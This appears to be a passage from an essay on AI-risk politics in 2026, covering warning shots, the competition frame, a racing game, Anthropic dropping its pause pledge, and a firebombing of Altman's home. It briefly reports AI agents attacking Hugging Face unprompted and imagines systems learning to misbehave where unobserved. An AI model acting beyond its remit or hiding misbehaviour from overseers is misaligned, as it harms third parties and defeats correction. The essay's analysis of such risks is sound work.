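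Huang was on a conference stage and Trump was on speakerphone, so this was a public performance that doesn't tell us what Trump believes in private. Still, a warning shot is supposed to persuade leaders who doubt the danger, and the summer's incidents hadn't yet persuaded the one who mattered most. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, Trump argued that if America doesn't have the technology, China will. An incident can't easily refute that argument, because a president who believes it could accept everything in METR's report and still want to go faster.

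### What was left by December

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause lasted 11 days. The company kept the repairs, including the restrictions on internet access, and continued to let METR and Redwood look at its internal systems.

The accord has become a little more definite. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. At the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that January date. Nobody can force a company to keep these promises, but anyone can now see whether it has missed a deadline, which was harder under the September version.

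Trump's tone softened in November. He told *60 Minutes* that "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't put America in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that it is unclear what he would accept. There had been no new incident on the scale of Hugging Face, but the Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. Kingdon's theory would explain this quite well, because the incidents had supplied the problem in July and the election changed the politics in November. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Duster's September report already described Trump as open to some guardrails.

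Later that month Trump and Xi met again in China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Military decisions were also a different problem from the one in July, when agents attacked without anyone telling them to and no soldiers were involved.

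*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a much stricter test, defining a warning shot as convincing if it leaves more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. The incidents of 2026 didn't come close to meeting it. The 70 or so British MPs and peers who backed a ban on superintelligence in September are about one in twenty of the members of Parliament's two houses. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the difficulty of keeping control of superintelligence, so her immediate prompt was an argument rather than an incident.

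Small responses can matter more later than they do at the time. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspected one another's plants and compared their safety records. It had no treaty behind it and no power outside the United States. After Chernobyl, seven years later, the world's nuclear operators copied it. The accord's auditors, the evaluators inside AI companies and the bills that campaigners have drafted could serve as models in the same way. But the nuclear operators acted only after a much worse accident, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that the world would get to use the lessons of a comparable AI accident.

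## Does grasping the stakes make people careful, or make them race?

In 2015, the year they helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both warned that AI could destroy humanity. They seem to have felt the gravity of AI in the way campaigners want politicians to feel it, and they responded by building the technology. Other people who took the danger seriously have done the same. Grasping how powerful AI could become tends to make people want to have it first. Fear of catastrophe can hold them back, but mainly when they expect their rivals to hold back too.

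### Hearing half of the argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained how a warning about AI could backfire in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI might plan to tell her first that it could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and then that building it carelessly could be dangerous. He starts with the power because it is easier to understand and because she won't care about the danger until she believes AI could be that powerful. But as soon as she believes it, she decides that people or countries she likes had better build it first, and she goes to help them.

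Karnofsky says the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main question is whether the right people or the wrong people build powerful AI. In the caution frame, it is whether a hasty race will make everyone lose. People who favor the competition frame tend to want faster development and a tougher line towards rival countries, while those who favor the caution frame want less investment and more trust between the major powers. Karnofsky saw some merit in both, but he expected most people to give competition too much weight. He worried most about national security officials, who are used to asking whether their country is ahead and less used to considering dangers that threaten every country at once.

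Adding that AI is dangerous may not help, because dangerous things sound powerful and governments often want them. The friend needs to hear that an AI could turn on the people who built it, and why that might happen. Karnofsky wants her to understand this well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion. Without that understanding, she may also relax too soon. He imagined companies training their systems until alarming incidents became rare. The public would then decide that the problem was solved, when the systems had only learned to misbehave where nobody would notice.

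He says he has seen the friend's story play out in several significant cases, but he doesn't name them, so readers can't check them. He also disagrees with people who think that warnings about AI have done more harm than good overall. Hearing both halves of the argument isn't always enough to make people careful. *AI 2027* describes the danger at length, and JD Vance still worried that a pause would let China win.

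### Why alarmed people built it

Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public when Musk sued OpenAI. OpenAI's founding announcement, which the AI Now Institute quotes, said that the damage human-level AI could do was as hard to imagine as the good. The founders made OpenAI a non-profit so that it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

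These founders knew the argument for caution and still chose to compete, because they believed that somebody would build AGI anyway. They also saw the danger of a race, and in 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first. But in 2021 some of its senior staff left to start Anthropic, now one of its main competitors, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed Google to move faster. OpenAI, founded to stop Google from building AGI alone, had helped create a race among at least three companies. Defenders can reply that Google would have built these systems regardless, perhaps in secret and with nobody close enough to hold it accountable, but we can't test that claim.

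In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an opponent of AGI, had done more to accelerate it than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy the irony and may have been partly teasing him. But if Altman was right, Yudkowsky's years of warnings had the effect on some readers that Karnofsky feared.

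Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case to governments for racing. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems before he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming. He thought people could learn to control superintelligence but could easily fail if they rushed. He wanted America to have a large lead over China because he thought a two-year lead would leave time for safety work and a two-month lead would not. To protect that lead, he wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better. He also predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running the effort, as it had run the Manhattan Project. He thought that once China saw it was losing, America could offer it a share of the benefits in return for ending the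 race.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on America keeping a large lead, but he published it where Chinese officials could read it too. If they believe America is months or years from a decisive military advantage, they have strong reason to spend more and steal what they can, which would shrink the lead that was supposed to give America time to be careful. He would answer that China will race as soon as it understands the stakes, so America gains nothing by waiting. Readers can't tell which government would have understood the stakes first if he hadn't published.

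### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, the company pledged in 2023 never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause when its safeguards fall short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

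Anthropic says it changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened, but it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, led the change and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years the company might well have systems that the old rules would require it to protect from hackers working for foreign governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or something equally burdensome.

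He also doubts that such a pause would alert anyone. A company can be unable to show that a system is safe long before it can show that the system is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models wouldn't help people build certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects outsiders to see a pause in that period as a false alarm, though he accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way to warn people. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

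Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic's employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, specifically in case other developers made no similar promises. He conceded that readers could easily have thought it was binding, and said that was Anthropic's fault.

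The critics' complaint about trust is fair even if the new policy is better. But Karnofsky had spent years explaining why AI might turn on its makers, so he knew the full argument. If he is right about what Anthropic would achieve by pausing alone, making its staff more frightened wouldn't have saved the pledge.

### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates why. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. They split a prize worth V equally if they make the same choice, but a developer that races alone takes all of it. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of L on each developer, including one that held back.

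If both hold back, each gets V/2. A developer that races alone expects (1 − p)V − pL. Racing alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only if

p < V / (2(V + L)).

When V and L are both 100, the limit is 0.25, so a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% would rather hold back as long as the other side does. If someone convinces it that the prize is worth 300 but tells it nothing new about the danger, the limit rises to 0.375 and the same developer races, as Karnofsky's friend did. If it learns instead that the loss from a catastrophe would be 900, with the prize still at 100, the limit falls to 0.05.

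The reasoning so far assumes that the other developer holds back. If the other developer races, the expected payoff is −pL from holding back and (1 − p)V/2 − pL from racing. Racing is better by (1 − p)V/2, which is positive for any p below 1. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so fear of it gives no reason to hold back. The table shows each side's expected payoffs when V and L are both 100.

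| What they do | Catastrophe 10% likely | Catastrophe 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races alone | 80 for the racer, −10 for the other | 20 for the racer, −40 for the other |
| Both race | 35 each | −10 each |

At 10%, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 35 instead of the 50 they would get if both held back. At 40%, each side does better by racing only if the other races, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

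The greater the danger, the less each side has to trust the other before holding back. If the danger is 40%, a developer should hold back when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. At 30% it needs to be about 78% sure, and at 60% only about 22%. So fear can make up for some missing trust, but as long as the danger is below 100%, a developer that is certain its rival will race should race too. The American and Soviet governments faced much the same problem in 1946, as did players of Intelligence Rising when they tried to keep their agreements.

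Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that the race changes when "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs "the fear of me losing to you". In the game, this holds if both sides have that fear and each knows the other has it. A president who privately becomes terrified of superintelligence but believes China's leaders aren't still has no reason to slow down.

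The game leaves out at least one thing that could favour caution. It assumes that a second racer adds no danger, though competition might make both sides cut corners. Suppose V and L are both 100, and one racer brings a 30% chance of catastrophe. If joining would raise that chance above about 53%, the other developer should stay out even though its rival is racing. If L were 900, a rise to about 34% would be enough. So someone who thinks each new competitor makes disaster noticeably more likely has a reason to hold back even if others don't.

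Alarmed founders tend to believe that their own company makes disaster less likely because it is more careful than the others. Altman wanted almost anyone but Google to build advanced AI first, Aschenbrenner preferred America to China, and Anthropic says it would lose its chance to do safety research if it fell behind. One of them may be right, but this belief makes racing seem responsible, and each company is judging its own carefulness.

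Anthropic's new policy includes a few promises that it will keep only if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. This approach makes sense when the danger is high, but it works only if rivals believe the promises. Anthropic had issued six versions of the policy by April 2026, the last of them five weeks after it dropped the pledge. A rival would be foolish to rely on a document that Anthropic can rewrite so easily, which is a good argument for outside inspectors or a law. The companies' pauses in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence about whether such promises would work, since a company gives up very little by stopping for 11 days.

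Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, possibly because he expects some other developers to race whatever Anthropic does. Those developers may think the danger is small, which would put them in the 10% column of the table, where no promise from a rival makes restraint worthwhile. They are also the best argument for trying to make people "feel the AI". If a demonstration moved them from 10% to 40%, they still might not stop, but an agreement to stop would become worth keeping.

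### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, thinks that talk of AGI and extinction helps AI companies whatever the speaker intends. The companies tell investors that AGI is nearly here, and that if one of them doesn't build it, another will. Governments can then treat the race as if it runs by itself, and neglect what AI is already doing to their citizens. The institute thinks that warnings of extinction also make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep a dangerous weapon from China, which has led to increasingly strict export controls. In its view, the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

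Karnofsky and the AI Now Institute disagree about most things, but both think that telling people how powerful AI will be encourages a race. OpenAI's early history supports this view. Aschenbrenner's career also fits the commercial part of the complaint, since he started an AI investment fund around the time he published his report.

The critique is weaker as an argument that the danger isn't real. Companies repeat claims that help them raise money, but some of those claims are true. The institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the results came out in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The question was also about AGI, and even a flawed system can do harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

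The sales explanation also doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI. ControlAI wants to outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. The institute could answer that their motives don't matter, because investors who hear that AI might take over the world mainly conclude that it works. That is possible, but the institute gives examples and doesn't measure the effect. Excitement about ChatGPT would explain much of the investment since 2022 even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

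Governments can also race without hearing any such warning. The institute recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. Superintelligence played hardly any part in the decision, and the money produced very little.

A speaker's requests help reveal his motives. An executive who says that AI could end the world and then asks for cheaper electricity and lighter rules is promoting his company's interests. If he instead asks for a rule that would stop his own next product, he is probably giving something up, although Vance suspected a trick there too, and a large company can often afford rules that would ruin a small one.

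### What fear costs the people who feel it

Nathan, a student who ran his university's effective altruism group, already believed that AI was dangerous. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good.) In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith's essay, he says that over about six months he came to accept on a gut level both that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off his exams and ran the group badly. He also thought less clearly and cared more about saving himself than about helping other people. He did examine his beliefs about AI more closely, but he didn't think this was worth the harm.

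He says other people might fare better because he had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time. He also had little to gain, since he had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. An emotional intervention may only harm officials and researchers who, like him, already act on their estimate of the risk without feeling it. Carlsmith replied that whether a gut feeling is accurate and whether it is good for you are separate questions. Another commenter knew of several people whom pessimism about AI had damaged. These few accounts don't show how common such harm is, but organisers who set out to frighten people could at least ask them afterwards about their sleep.

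Fear can also turn into fatalism, as it did for the American teenagers who expected nuclear annihilation and withdrew from politics. Powerful people who become fatalistic may race instead of withdrawing. Altman's email to Musk began from the belief that nobody could stop AI. In the game, that belief amounts to certainty that the other side will race, which makes racing the best reply unless disaster is certain. A campaigner who convinces a chief executive that superintelligence is coming soon and that governments are hopeless may therefore give him a reason to build it.

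The worst harm these interventions could cause is violence. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. About an hour and a half later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) announced the state charges, and KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. The man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

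In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos says that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home was carrying a document in which he claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman. One part was about "our impending extinction", and another listed the names and apparent addresses of other AI executives and investors. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) adds that he published six long posts between January and March, including one warning that AI would wipe out humanity.

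If he wrote these things, he was afraid of extinction, but that doesn't establish why he did what prosecutors allege. His lawyer says that he was in acute psychosis and that the district attorney has oversimplified the case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a person in a psychotic state may seize on a fear from the world around him. A shooting outside the house two days later shouldn't count as a second example, because the police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports no motive.

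A single attack doesn't show that warnings about AI make people violent, and the great majority of those who hear them do nothing. But campaigners who reach millions have to think about very rare reactions, because a reaction seen in one viewer in a million would happen about ten times in an audience of ten million. Altman wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

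PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack. It said the man had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other part in its work. A moderator had warned him in December after he wrote that it was time to act. The group argues that people with legitimate fears need peaceful ways to act on them, or some will act alone. That is plausible and fits what health researchers have found about fear and efficacy. But this man had already found a group that offered petitions and lawful protest, and that did not prevent the attack.
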